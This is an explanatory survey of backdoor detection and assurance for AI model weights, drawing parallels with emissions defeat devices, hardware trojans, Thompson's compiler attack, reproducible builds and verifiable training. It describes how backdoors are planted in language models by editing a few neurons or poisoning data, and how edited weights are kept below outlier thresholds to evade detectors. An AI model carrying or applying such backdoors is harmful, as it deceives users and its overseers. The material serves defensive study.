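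The best-known result concerns diesel cars. Regulators measured exhaust gases in standardized tests under controlled conditions. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explained how this black-box testing had left room for cheating. Volkswagen's engine software detected test conditions and changed how the engine ran. Like a hardware trojan, it had a trigger, but here the trigger turned on the good behavior, and the bad behavior occurred in ordinary driving. Contag and colleagues wrote software that searches firmware for known versions of this logic and confirms what they do. In about 900 firmware images, it found more than 400 with a potential defeat device. They also found a second family of defeat devices at Fiat Chrysler.

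In UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, researcher Kirill Levchenko said, "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore." A dynamometer is the test stand on which a car runs in place. Domke and Burger's *10 years of Dieselgate* describes the reverse engineering of dozens of engine controllers and reports that courts more often than not considered the suspicious logic a defeat device.

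This is strong evidence that inspection can find conditional behavior that official tests miss. But it helped that the examiners knew roughly what to look for, since a defeat device has to recognize a test somehow, and that they were reading code that programmers had written.

AI systems are starting to do this kind of work, with mixed results. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, gave AI agents compiled programs and standard reverse-engineering tools, but no source code. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 49 percent of the tasks and often flagged safe software as dangerous, according to Quesma, the company that ran the test. Vendors can also obfuscate a program, rearranging it to make it harder to understand. In 2026, a customer of the security firm Quarkslab said that AI had made obfuscation pointless. The firm tried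 AI agents on a series of hardened programs and concluded in *Defeating AI-assisted reverse engineering* that the customer was "not right, but not entirely wrong either".

### Olah's comparison with a compiled program

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah carries this experience over to neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's internals, how it computes its answers. Olah calls the parallel with reverse engineering "quite a deep analogy" and matches the parts as follows:

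| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary file | Parameters (the weights) |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Contents of memory | Activations, the values inside the network as it runs |
| Variable | Neuron, or a direction in a layer's activations |

His main argument is that a network's parameters, like a program's code, are a finite description of everything it does. Nobody can understand a large network by going through its possible inputs, because there are too many. Even a black-and-white image of 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions. Programmers face the same problem with an unknown program, and they solve it by reading the code, which compactly describes what the program does for every input. The largest networks have very many parameters, but an operating system is large too, and people often manage to understand one eventually.

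The comparison holds in that meaning depends on context in both cases. A reader learns little from the statement y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Likewise, a weight describes how one activation affects a later one, so a reader can understand it only by knowing what both activations represent.

The variables are harder to inspect. Most bytes in a computer's memory hold one thing at a time, so a reverse engineer can study them separately. Some neurons also respond to one recognizable thing, but Olah notes that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. He considers it essential to split activations into parts that people can understand independently, and he expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

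The comparison is also limited because decompiling firmware recovers a structure that once existed, whereas with weights "there was never anything like source code in the middle", according to the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. An examiner of weights therefore has to construct a description and can't be sure that a short one exists.

The analogy is a good argument that the information is in the file, but it doesn't show how much work it takes to extract. Examiners looking for a backdoor may not need most of that information. Contag and colleagues found the logic that recognized a test without having to understand the entire engine controller.

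### What an examiner can do with weights

In several practical respects weights are easier to study than anything in the hardware cases.

An examiner of model weights starts with a perfect copy, because a checkpoint with the right hash contains exactly the numbers that the publisher released. Almost every published method for analyzing netlists assumes a netlist without errors, but Karadağ and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic for chips, where dust or an uneven cut can hide a wire.

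An examiner can also run a model on any input and save every internal value, including the output of each neuron. Klix and colleagues needed a custom circuit board just to record the signals at the edge of their chip, and had to simulate the signals inside it.

A logic gate outputs only 0 or 1, but a network's output usually changes smoothly, so the examiner can also calculate gradients, which measure how much the output would change if any weight or input changed slightly. In the small network described earlier, the gradient for the weight w₁₁ at the input (3, 0.5) is 3, which is why raising that weight by 0.1 added 0.3 to the output. One backward pass through a large model gives the gradients for all its weights, and search methods use gradients to look for triggers. These methods can miss a neuron that is completely inactive on the input being examined, because its gradient there is zero.

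Edits to a model's weights can be undone, whereas cutting a wire on a chip is usually permanent. An examiner can switch a neuron off, run the model again, compare the answers and restore the old value.

Finally, examining weights leaves them intact, whereas examining a chip usually destroys it. Many laboratories can study the same checkpoint at once, and their findings apply to every copy with the same hash. With a signature, users can also confirm that the file they downloaded is the one the laboratories examined.

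### Reading a change in the weights

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tests how much anyone can read from weights today, using Gemma 3 270M, a small model with 270 million parameters. In the scenario, a company trusts a base model and receives a fine-tuned version of it, along with a brief stating what the fine-tuning was meant to change. The brief supplies part of the specification that weights otherwise lack.

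A script subtracts the old weights from the new ones and lists on a single page the tokens (the words and word fragments the model writes) that the change affects most. It does this without running any text through either model. A large language model (LLM) then reads the page and the brief and judges whether the update does anything security-relevant that the brief doesn't cover. In the backdoored versions, a secret phrase made the model write code that sent its web requests to a different address.

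The LLM flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models from their weights, without needing a trigger, and correctly described the changed address in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2 percent. When Bulut deleted the lines of the page that showed the new address, the LLM flagged none of the 47, so it had been relying on those lines. When the brief permitted the change, it flagged one.

The same method found none of 12 backdoors that altered a single character of the address. It also found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a model to fine-tune it. Comparing the two models' outputs on six example tasks helped the LLM find 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. In this experiment, running the model was at least as informative as reading its weights. The method also needs a trusted original for comparison, and Bulut didn't test an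 attacker who knew about it.

### Lazarus and the case for auditing weights

Microsoft's experiment in editing a few neurons is both a warning about weights and the main case for inspecting them. Microsoft Research announced the experiment on November 10, 2026. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) call the method Lazarus in *Lazare, veni foras*. Claude Code, an AI agent running Opus 4.5, had discovered the core idea on its own that February.

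The attack is very hard to notice from the model's behavior. In an 8-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, the researchers changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. The edited model predicted the attacker's command at least 98.8 percent of the time in recorded agent sessions containing the trigger, and never in those without the trigger. The researchers also edited Qwen3.6-27B, which then solved 37 of 88 tasks on a benchmark of command-line work, compared with 41 before the edit. Users would notice the drop only if they knew the original score, and even then they might attribute it to chance.

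The weights reveal more about the edit. The edited neurons used to contribute almost nothing, and to override the words the model would otherwise produce, they need weights that look unusual next to those of their neighbors.

Zeng and colleagues built a detector that looks for such neurons near the end of the network and needs no clean copy of the model. It calculates five numbers per checkpoint. Two, inspired by an LLM's analysis, measure how unusually large or small the most extreme neuron's weights are. The other three, based on the researchers' own theory of the edit, describe the neuron with the largest output weights, including, for instance, whether it pushes the model toward one particular token. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines the five numbers into a probability that someone edited the checkpoint, and the detector flags any checkpoint above 50 percent.

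The researchers had 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. They fitted the detector on 151 of these and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4 percent) and 3 of 31 unedited ones (9.7 percent). Using only the two LLM-inspired numbers, the detector caught just as many edited checkpoints but flagged 32 percent of the unedited ones.

In a separate experiment, two LLMs each audited all 217 checkpoints. They received one checkpoint per session, with no clean copy and no hint about the attack, and had two hours to examine the weights and run the model. They could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

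| Method | Edited checkpoints flagged | Unedited checkpoints flagged | Unedited checkpoints without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-number detector | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (72.8%) | 1 of 103 (1.0%) | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56.1%) | 2 of 103 (1.9%) | 5 |

All the clean checkpoints come from the same public collection, so the false-positive rates must differ for other reasons. The detector has to classify every checkpoint, and its cutoff was set for a collection in which about half the checkpoints had been edited. The LLMs could decline to answer, and GPT-6 Astra did so on every unedited checkpoint except the one it wrongly flagged, so its 1 percent rate is little evidence that it can recognize a clean model. Claude Opus 5.5 called 96 of the 103 clean, but it also called 47 edited checkpoints clean, so its low false-positive rate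 came with many missed backdoors. The samples are also small, and with 3 errors in 31, the detector's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 26 percent.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that companies should treat weights like code, auditing them before deployment and monitoring later updates. They want model hubs to scan every checkpoint with AI agents and show the result before anyone downloads it. They also tell users to treat an audit as evidence rather than a guarantee, and to limit what an agent may do.

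The results support that advice, but with a large reservation, because the detector was tested only on this family of edits, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. Its designers knew how the edit worked, and all the edited checkpoints used to fit and test it were variants of the same three models. An attacker who used another method, or adjusted this one to make the neurons less conspicuous, might be much harder to detect. The LLM audits, with detection rates of 56 and 73 percent, are probably a better guide to how an examiner would fare against an unfamiliar technique.

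Such results can easily mislead. In an earlier trial, an auditor running Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in one checkpoint, but its instructions included an example that happened to name one of the edited locations. A second auditor, given the clean version of the same model, mistook a harmless quirk in the model's activations for tampering.

### One backdoored checkpoint in a thousand

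A false-positive rate of 9.7 percent may sound tolerable, but for a model hub it would be a serious problem, because nearly all the checkpoints it scans are presumably clean. Nobody knows what share of public checkpoints contain a backdoor. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000, and a hub scans 100,000 checkpoints with the Lazarus detector. Then:

- 100 checkpoints are backdoored, and the detector flags about 91 of them.
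- 99,900 are clean, and the detector flags about 9,670 of them.
- Of some 9,760 flags in total, 91 are correct, which is 0.9 percent.

The hub's staff would have to investigate about 107 flags for every real backdoor. A pass would be fairly informative, because only about 9 of the roughly 90,000 checkpoints that passed would have a backdoor, or about 1 in 10,500 instead of 1 in 1,000. Both results assume every backdoor is of the kind the detector was built for.

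A second check on the flagged checkpoints would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first check's. The table below shows two versions of this second check, one with the same error rates as the first and one with the error rates of Claude Opus 5.5.

| Checks a checkpoint must fail | Backdoored, flagged (of 100) | Clean, flagged (of 99,900) | Flags that are correct | Flags per real backdoor |
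|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 91 | 9,670 | 0.9% | 107 |
| Detector and a second check with the same rates | 84 | 936 | 8% | 12 |
| Detector and a check with Opus 5.5's rates | 51 | 188 | 21% | 5 |

The second check cuts false alarms by a factor of ten or more, but each added check misses some real backdoors. In the last row, the hub misses almost half of them. The false-positive rate used in that row is based on just two wrongly flagged checkpoints.

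Independent checks are hard to find. If some clean models have odd-looking neurons, a second method that also measures the size of weights will probably flag the same models, and the hub will still get about 107 flags per backdoor. A second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence, such as the model's behavior.

Scanners for ordinary malware already work this way. On October 18, 2025, VirusTotal (2025), a service that scans files for malware, received 9,981 new programs for Apple computers. Between them, its more than 70 antivirus engines flagged 67 of these programs. An AI tool analyzed the same programs without seeing those results. It judged 30 files flagged by Microsoft's engine to be harmless, and a manual review agreed. But the AI tool itself flagged 164 programs, so using it only to filter the engines' alarms would be very different from adding its alarms to theirs.

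Flagged weights are also easier to recheck than flagged chips. A two-hour LLM audit of every flagged checkpoint would take about 19,500 hours of machine time, which the hub could spread over many machines. Chip examiners with the same error rates would have to destroy additional samples to check each flag.

A much larger share of the detector's flags would also be correct among files that are already suspect. Among checkpoints from unknown uploaders, or files that fail a signature check, perhaps 1 in 10 has a backdoor. About half of the flags in that group would be correct even without a second check.

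## The view that only control over production gives assurance

An audit that finds nothing rules out only the kinds of backdoor it can detect. Supporters of production controls think better tools won't remove this limit, because an attacker can study the tools before building the backdoor. They want a model's maker to show how the weights were produced, in a form that others can check.

### Handcrafted weights

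Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) made an early case for this view in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They planted backdoors in finished image classifiers by editing the weights directly. They looked for neurons that could be removed without reducing accuracy, made them react strongly to a trigger pattern, and connected them to the label the attacker wanted. The trigger worked at least 96 percent of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by about three percentage points at most. Most researchers had assumed that attackers plant backdoors by training on poisoned data, and had built detectors for the traces this leaves.

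They then adapted the attack to evade defenses. Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, searches for the smallest patch of pixels that pushes a model toward one label. When the trigger was larger than 12 by 12 pixels, the detection rate on the digit classifiers dropped to 10 percent, while the trigger still worked more than 98 percent of the time. The researchers also kept edited weights below the largest weight already in the layer, so that a search for outliers would miss them. Microsoft's detector for Lazarus edits relies on outliers, so the same limit might defeat it.

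Hong and colleagues compare the customer to someone who sends a specification to a contractor and gets back a compiled program. Scanners can recognize malicious code that somebody has seen before, but no automatic tool can find every new backdoor in a binary. An attacker can set each of a network's millions or billions of weights freely, so they expect "no complete defense" for networks either. They concede that for any one backdoored network, some test exists that would expose it. Their claim therefore concerns attackers who know the test, and it is compatible with audits catching many backdoors made by people who don't. (Cryptographers have also proved stronger results for specially constructed networks.)

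They conclude that customers should ask for proof that the training followed their instructions, rather than ask whether an arbitrary network contains a backdoor. In 2022 they thought such proofs were possible in principle but not yet efficient. Chip buyers and software distributors had already spent decades on the same problem.

### Foundries, split manufacturing and logic locking

In *TroLLoc*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain why chip buyers can't rely on testing to detect trojans. Many tests need a golden reference, a trusted version of the chip to compare against, and a buyer who distrusts the foundry has none. Normal variation between chips hides a trojan's small effects on power or speed. One published trojan may need only 20 placement sites, the slots that gates fit into, and even a densely packed layout has that many free.

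The simplest way to control production is to choose the factory. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, accredits companies for design, manufacturing, packaging and testing, and Chen and Shen's *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms* reports on its list. This arrangement hides the design from outsiders, but an accredited foundry sees all of it, so a malicious insider could still alter it. The Department of Defense's 2018 budget put the cost of its trusted foundry line at $49 million to $87 million a year, which excludes much of what the government pays for the chips. I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* gives an idea of the larger sums.

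The best-documented weakness of this system is commercial. Federal News Network reported that IBM transferred its chip business in 2015 to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company that became the Pentagon's sole provider. The US Government Accountability Office criticized the Pentagon for depending on one source and neglecting the alternatives. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) described the United States as "clearly now behind" in the most advanced manufacturing. A buyer who insists on a trusted foundry may therefore have to accept older technology.

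Split manufacturing lets the buyer use an advanced foundry without revealing the full design to it. The untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted plant adds the upper layers. The first foundry sees the gates but not all the connections, so it can't easily tell which gates are worth attacking. The buyer pays for a second plant and for aligning the two halves precisely. The Potomac Institute's *TSFA Exec Summary* favors the method because it works with any foundry for the first half. However, design software tends to place connected gates close together. *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2013) used this tendency to guess 96 percent of the missing connections correctly.

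Logic locking hides part of the circuit's function behind a secret key. Suppose the designer wants y = a AND b, and builds

y = (a AND b) XOR k

where k is one bit of the key. With k = 0 the circuit works, and with k = 1 every output is wrong. In other places the designer arranges the gates so that 1 is the right value. A foundry that doesn't know the key sees a circuit with 2ⁿ possible functions for n key bits. After manufacture, the owner loads the key into protected memory on the chip. The cost is extra gates, some loss of speed and the protected memory.

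An attacker with a working chip can often solve for the key. A program finds an input for which the remaining candidate keys give different outputs, the attacker tries it on the chip, and the program discards every key that gives the wrong output. A foundry has no working chip while it makes the first batch, but it could buy one before making the second. Other attacks don't need a working chip. MuxLink learns how gates usually connect by training on the unlocked parts of a design, then predicts the hidden connections. Wang and colleagues designed a locking scheme to resist such predictions and packed the layout to leave less room for a trojan. The scheme withstood their tests, but researchers in the same field have broken many earlier ones.

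| Arrangement | What it hides, and from whom | Main cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted foundry | The design, from everyone outside the vetted companies | Dedicated contracts, often older technology | Insiders see everything; suppliers can leave the market |
| Split manufacturing | The upper wiring, from the foundry that makes the transistors | A second plant and precise alignment | Guessing connections from the position of gates |
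| Logic locking | The key, and so part of the function, from the foundry | Extra gates and protected memory | Solving for the key, or predicting it from the design |

Only the first of these carries over easily to models. A company can train in-house or hire a trainer it has vetted. Splitting and locking work because a factory can build a circuit without knowing what it does, but a trainer normally needs the data and the objective in usable form, which it also needs to design a backdoor.

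### Thompson's compiler

Software distributors have concentrated on making production checkable by outsiders. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how hard that can be in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler is itself a program, and programmers usually compile each new version with the previous one. Thompson's attack goes like this:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds code that accepts a secret password. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can find the change.
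2. The attacker makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it adds both changes to the result. The attacker then compiles this version.
3. The attacker restores the compiler's original source and keeps the infected binary.

From then on, all the source code is clean, and each infected compiler passes the backdoor on to the next. Thompson's moral was, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

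### Reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling

A build is reproducible if the same source in the same build environment always produces a bit-for-bit identical binary. Outsiders can then rebuild a program and compare hashes, so an intruder on the distributor's build server can't alter the binary unnoticed. To make a build reproducible, programmers have to remove everything that varies between builds, such as timestamps.

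Debian, a volunteer-run Linux distribution, has gone a long way toward this. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages must be reproducible to enter "testing," the collection that becomes the next release, and that packages already there must not become less reproducible. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that more than 98 percent of builds were reproduced, although the release team still allows exceptions.

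Reproducible builds alone don't stop Thompson's attack. If everyone rebuilds with the same infected compiler, everyone gets the same infected binary and the hashes match.

David A. Wheeler's answer, which he set out most fully in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), uses a second compiler. Call the suspect compiler binary A, its source code s, and the second compiler T. An examiner first compiles s with A and confirms that the result is A again. Then:

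1. The examiner compiles s with T and gets a new compiler, X₁. Its instructions differ from A's, because T translates code in its own way, but it should behave as A does, since both come from s.
2. The examiner compiles s with X₁ and gets X₂.
3. The examiner compares X₂ with A, bit by bit.

Two programs that behave identically produce the same output from the same input, so X₂ should equal A. If A carries Thompson's backdoor and T doesn't, X₁ and X₂ are both clean, and X₂ doesn't match A. T can have faults and needn't be fully trustworthy, as long as it doesn't contain a backdoor that affects this particular compiler in the same way. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both A and T. A match establishes that the binary corresponds to its source, but not that the source is free of malicious code.

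### Why honest training runs differ

For a model, the training data and code correspond to source code, the training run to compilation, and the weights to the binary. The equivalent of a reproducible build is retraining that gives exactly the same weights. In ordinary practice this fails even if everyone is honest and uses the same random seed, mainly because rounding errors differ between runs.

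The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds after each addition. A machine that keeps three digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times, but it computes 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101, because it rounds 100.8 up. Training involves enormous numbers of such sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among thousands of parallel units and combines the parts in an order that depends on the hardware, so another chip model may get a different last digit. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes: some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice; some treat extremely small numbers as zero; and different chips draw different random numbers from the same seed.

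These differences grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single bit in the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model. An examiner who retrains a model and gets different weights therefore can't tell from the mismatch whether somebody cheated.

### Replaying a run step by step

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn removed these causes. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order on every kind of hardware, calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position, and keeps the data in the same order however many machines take part. They used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. They released the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each step. Anyone with a suitable GPU or an ordinary processor can recompute a step and check that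 every bit matches.

The run had roughly 85,000 steps of 4.7 million tokens each. At the speed Gensyn measured on its own GPUs, one GPU would need about 15 minutes per step, or about 2.4 years for the whole run. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check different steps.

Exactness made training take about five times as long as with standard software on the same six machines, and Open-1B does worse on benchmarks than a similar model that others trained on ten times as many tokens. The slowdown may be temporary. *CertiSum* (2026) describes training in a 4-bit number format that gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips and is often faster than ordinary 16-bit training. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, is also deterministic from end to end. This suggests that deterministic training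 is practical for large developers on their own machines, though it doesn't guarantee that others could reproduce the results on theirs.

Replay on unrelated hardware is the closest equivalent in training to diverse double-compiling, but it is incomplete in one respect because Gensyn's auditors all use the same arithmetic library, which the company calls proprietary. If that library altered the training whenever certain data appeared, every auditor would reproduce the altered weights, just as Debian's volunteers would reproduce an infected compiler. An independently written library that follows the same rounding rules would provide the check that the second compiler provides in Wheeler's method.

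Almost no one can afford a complete rerun of the largest models' training, so outsiders need a cheaper check. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. With Open-1B's overhead, a billion-dollar run would cost about five billion, and a full replay would cost about another five billion.

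### Spot checks

In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves checkpoints during training and records the data used between them. A verifier recomputes a few segments and accepts the log if the results are close to the saved checkpoints. The verifier can't require an exact match because of rounding differences, and this tolerance gives cheats some room. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) notes that later researchers constructed false logs that passed the check and took less computation to produce than honest training.

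Nguyen and colleagues choose the segments only after the trainer has committed to the checkpoints. If a share s of the segments is false, checking k random segments catches at least one with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If half the run is false, five checks catch the fraud 97 percent of the time. That works well for their main concern, scientists who invent results. A backdoor is harder to catch, because a few poisoned examples can be enough to plant one. If only one segment in a thousand is false, five checks catch it 0.5 percent of the time, and the verifier needs about 3,000 checks to reach 95 percent. In their tests on very small networks, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining, mostly because the verifier trained a reference model for comparison.

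*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that checks training while it runs. The software records fingerprints of the weights and the data at every update and recomputes a random 1 percent of updates on the spot. On a model with two billion parameters, this slowed training by at most 19 percent. It almost always detected undeclared data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. An older statistical method, which looks for signs that a model has recently memorized the declared data, was poor at detecting added data.

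However, Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly over the run. If an attacker could fit that data into ten updates, a 1 percent sample of updates would miss all ten about 90 percent of the time. The checking program also runs on the trainer's machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume the trainer can't forge its behavior, but cryptographers broke a well-known early scheme of this kind within a few years.

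### Proofs that hide the data

Hong and colleagues had hoped for a zero-knowledge proof, a short mathematical certificate that a computation followed stated rules. A customer can check it quickly without seeing the data or the weights, and doesn't have to trust the trainer's hardware. But the proof is slow to make. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of fine-tuning with a small adapter takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

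Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, think a different design could make such proofs practical for the initial training of frontier models. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away and list 13 open problems.

Some newer proofs need less computation because they establish less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that the released weights reach a claimed score on chosen texts, however those weights were produced. This guards against exaggerated performance claims but, like a signed benchmark score, offers little protection against backdoors.

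| Method | Largest model in the tests | What a successful check establishes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-exact replay (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.6 billion parameters | Every checked step ran exactly as declared | Training about 5 times slower, plus the replay |
| Spot checks during training (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Large amounts of undeclared data are unlikely | Training up to 19 percent slower |
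| Spot checks afterwards (Nguyen and colleagues) | 0.5 million | Large-scale fabrication is unlikely | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning steps (cited by Xia and colleagues) | 13 billion | The proven step followed the rules | About 1,000 times the step |

Verifiable training has moved from a proposal in 2022 to working systems for small language models, but none of these systems has certified a complete training run of a frontier model.

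### Debian's search for a model's source code

All these checks depend on agreement about what the trainer has to declare. Debian's developers argued about this in 2025, because their guidelines require source code for everything in the main archive. A *Proposal* (2025) by Mo Zhou would have excluded any model whose publisher withheld the training data or the training program, even if the weights had a free license.

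Aigars Mahinovs (2025) objected that people normally adapt a model from its weights and need the original data only to recreate it. Russ Allbery (2025) replied to such arguments that source code should also let people see how the software came about. He expected backdoors to be hard to find even with the training data, but thought the data at least made finding them possible. Stefano Zacchiroli (2025) suggested that a model might be the first kind of software with several source codes, one for fine-tuning and another for retraining.

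The second kind matters to someone worried about backdoors. Weights are a convenient starting point for changes, but anyone who starts from them also inherits whatever the first trainer put in them.

GNU Backgammon contains the weights of a small neural network. Pappacoda (2025) pointed out in *why you cannot apt install an llm yet* that nobody in Debian cared about their source for more than 20 years. Zacchiroli tracked down the training program and the data, partly through private messages, but couldn't rerun the training. The first obstacle was that the program needs Python 2, an obsolete version of the language. A buildable source for a model therefore has to include the data in its original order, the code, the random seed, the software environment and, for an exact match, the rules for rounding. Open-1B comes close to providing all of these. For larger models, Debian would also have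 to store terabytes of data or rely on an outside archive.

Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025 because he considered the community "underprepared to vote." Allbery agreed and admitted that the developers, himself included, hadn't thought the matter through as well as they had believed.

### An honest run on poisoned data

Suppose a developer publishes everything, and volunteers reproduce every step of the training. If the dataset contains a few hundred documents that train the model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input, the volunteers will reproduce the backdoor bit for bit. Donaghy and colleagues claim only that an audit can expose backdoors from *undisclosed* data, so even a perfect audit would certify this model.

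Supporters of production controls answer with data provenance, a signed record of where each part of the dataset came from and who filtered or changed it. If the record is complete and the replay matches, nobody edited the weights by hand, which rules out attacks like Lazarus and those of Hong and colleagues before release. The attacker has to leave the poison in a dataset that others can search. If somebody later discovers the backdoor, investigators can look for the documents responsible, find out who supplied them, and train a new model without them.

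But someone still has to recognize the poisoned text. Open-1B's dataset would take one person more than 2,000 years to read. A model of the same size could process it with about a third of the computation used in training, since reading requires no weight updates, but it might not notice a well-disguised document. For text from the open web, a signed record often contains only an address and a date, which are little help in judging the writer's intentions.

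Many developers also won't publish their data, for commercial or legal reasons. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a partial solution called ZkAudit. The developer commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that the weights were trained on that dataset. Auditors can later request calculations on the hidden data, such as a count of how often a phrase occurs. This helps an auditor who already suspects a particular phrase, but one with no suspicion learns much less than someone who can browse the data.

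The record may also lead back to another model. Developers increasingly train on text written by other models, and use models to select and grade the rest. If one of those models has a backdoor, it could introduce poisoned examples into the data, and its weights are as opaque as the ones under examination. This is close to Thompson's situation, in which each compiler came from an earlier one. Wheeler's method doesn't work here, because a second model would write different text, and training on different text gives different weights even if both models are clean.

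## Whether backdoors enter before or after an artifact is signed

Supporters of signing and supporters of production controls agree that a signature exposes changes made after signing, but not a backdoor that was already there. They disagree about which threat is more serious. Chips, firmware and ordinary software have a longer history of incidents than models do, so it makes sense to look at them first.

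### Two disputed hardware cases

The ProASIC3 is an FPGA that the American company Actel, later part of Microsemi, designed for military and industrial customers. In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) showed that they could read the configuration back out of a programmed chip, which its documentation said nobody could do. They sent undocumented commands to the chip's JTAG port, a standard connection for testing, and measured faint electrical signals as the chip responded. This let them recover a secret key that gave them access to the configuration.

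Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012) collected the replies. One researcher suspected that Actel had bought the JTAG block ready-made and regarded the function as a debugging aid. He thought it highly improbable that the factory had added anything so complex. Microsemi said that it disabled the chip's internal test facility in all shipped devices, and that only a customer's own passcode could reopen it. Skorobogatov and Woods answered that they could extract the passcode too, and that one key worked in every chip of four product families. In their view, a test command becomes a backdoor when it gives access to a customer's design that is supposed to be unreachable.

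The two sides disagree less about the facts than about whether to call the function a backdoor. Skorobogatov reports in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi later confirmed that the function was the factory test interface. He adds that he and Woods never accused China, although many blogs said so after an early draft became public by accident. The function was therefore probably part of the design from the start, and nobody has shown that its purpose was malicious. Signing the customer's bitstream would have made no difference, because the weakness is in the silicon and only a new chip design can remove it.

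In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added chips the size of a grain of rice to server boards made by Supermicro. According to the trade publication DCD, Bloomberg claimed the chips gave access to the data centers of more than 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. If the report was true, the backdoor entered during manufacture, and signatures on the servers' software could have remained valid because an extra chip need not alter the signed files.

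Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story, and IT Pro's *US DHS and UK's NCSC defend Apple and Amazon's denial* reported that the American and British security agencies had no reason to doubt them. Supermicro hired the investigators Nardello & Co., who tested boards in current production and versions sold to Apple and Amazon, examined software and design files, and found nothing, according to MacRumors (2018). The original reporters, Robertson and Riley, stood by their work and wrote in *The Long Hack* (2021) that the first article had captured only part of a larger chain of events. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, called the first article "contentious and widely disputed".

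A test of sample boards can't rule out implants in a few servers meant for particular customers. But in eight years nobody has publicly produced one of the chips, so the story shouldn't count as a confirmed case.

As of December 2026, 21 years after the Defense Science Board's warning, nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in the strict sense, meaning a malicious circuit that one party built into a chip and another discovered in use. This is weak evidence that such trojans are rare, because few chips are ever examined thoroughly.

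### Five attacks on firmware and software

Firmware and software have a much better record, in the sense that the attacks certainly happened.

In 2015 the security company Kaspersky described the Equation Group, a group of hackers widely linked to the US National Security Agency. They could rewrite the firmware of hard disks in computers they had already broken into, long after the disks were delivered. They generally needed no valid signature, because many drives of the time accepted new firmware without checking for one.

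In December 2015, Juniper found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its firewalls. Somebody had inserted it into Juniper's own code before the company signed the releases, so it reached customers in official versions with valid signatures. One change added a master password that looked like debugging text. Another replaced a constant used to generate random numbers, which let whoever had chosen the new constant decrypt private traffic. A reviewer would have seen one long number in place of another, and someone reading model weights is in a similar position.

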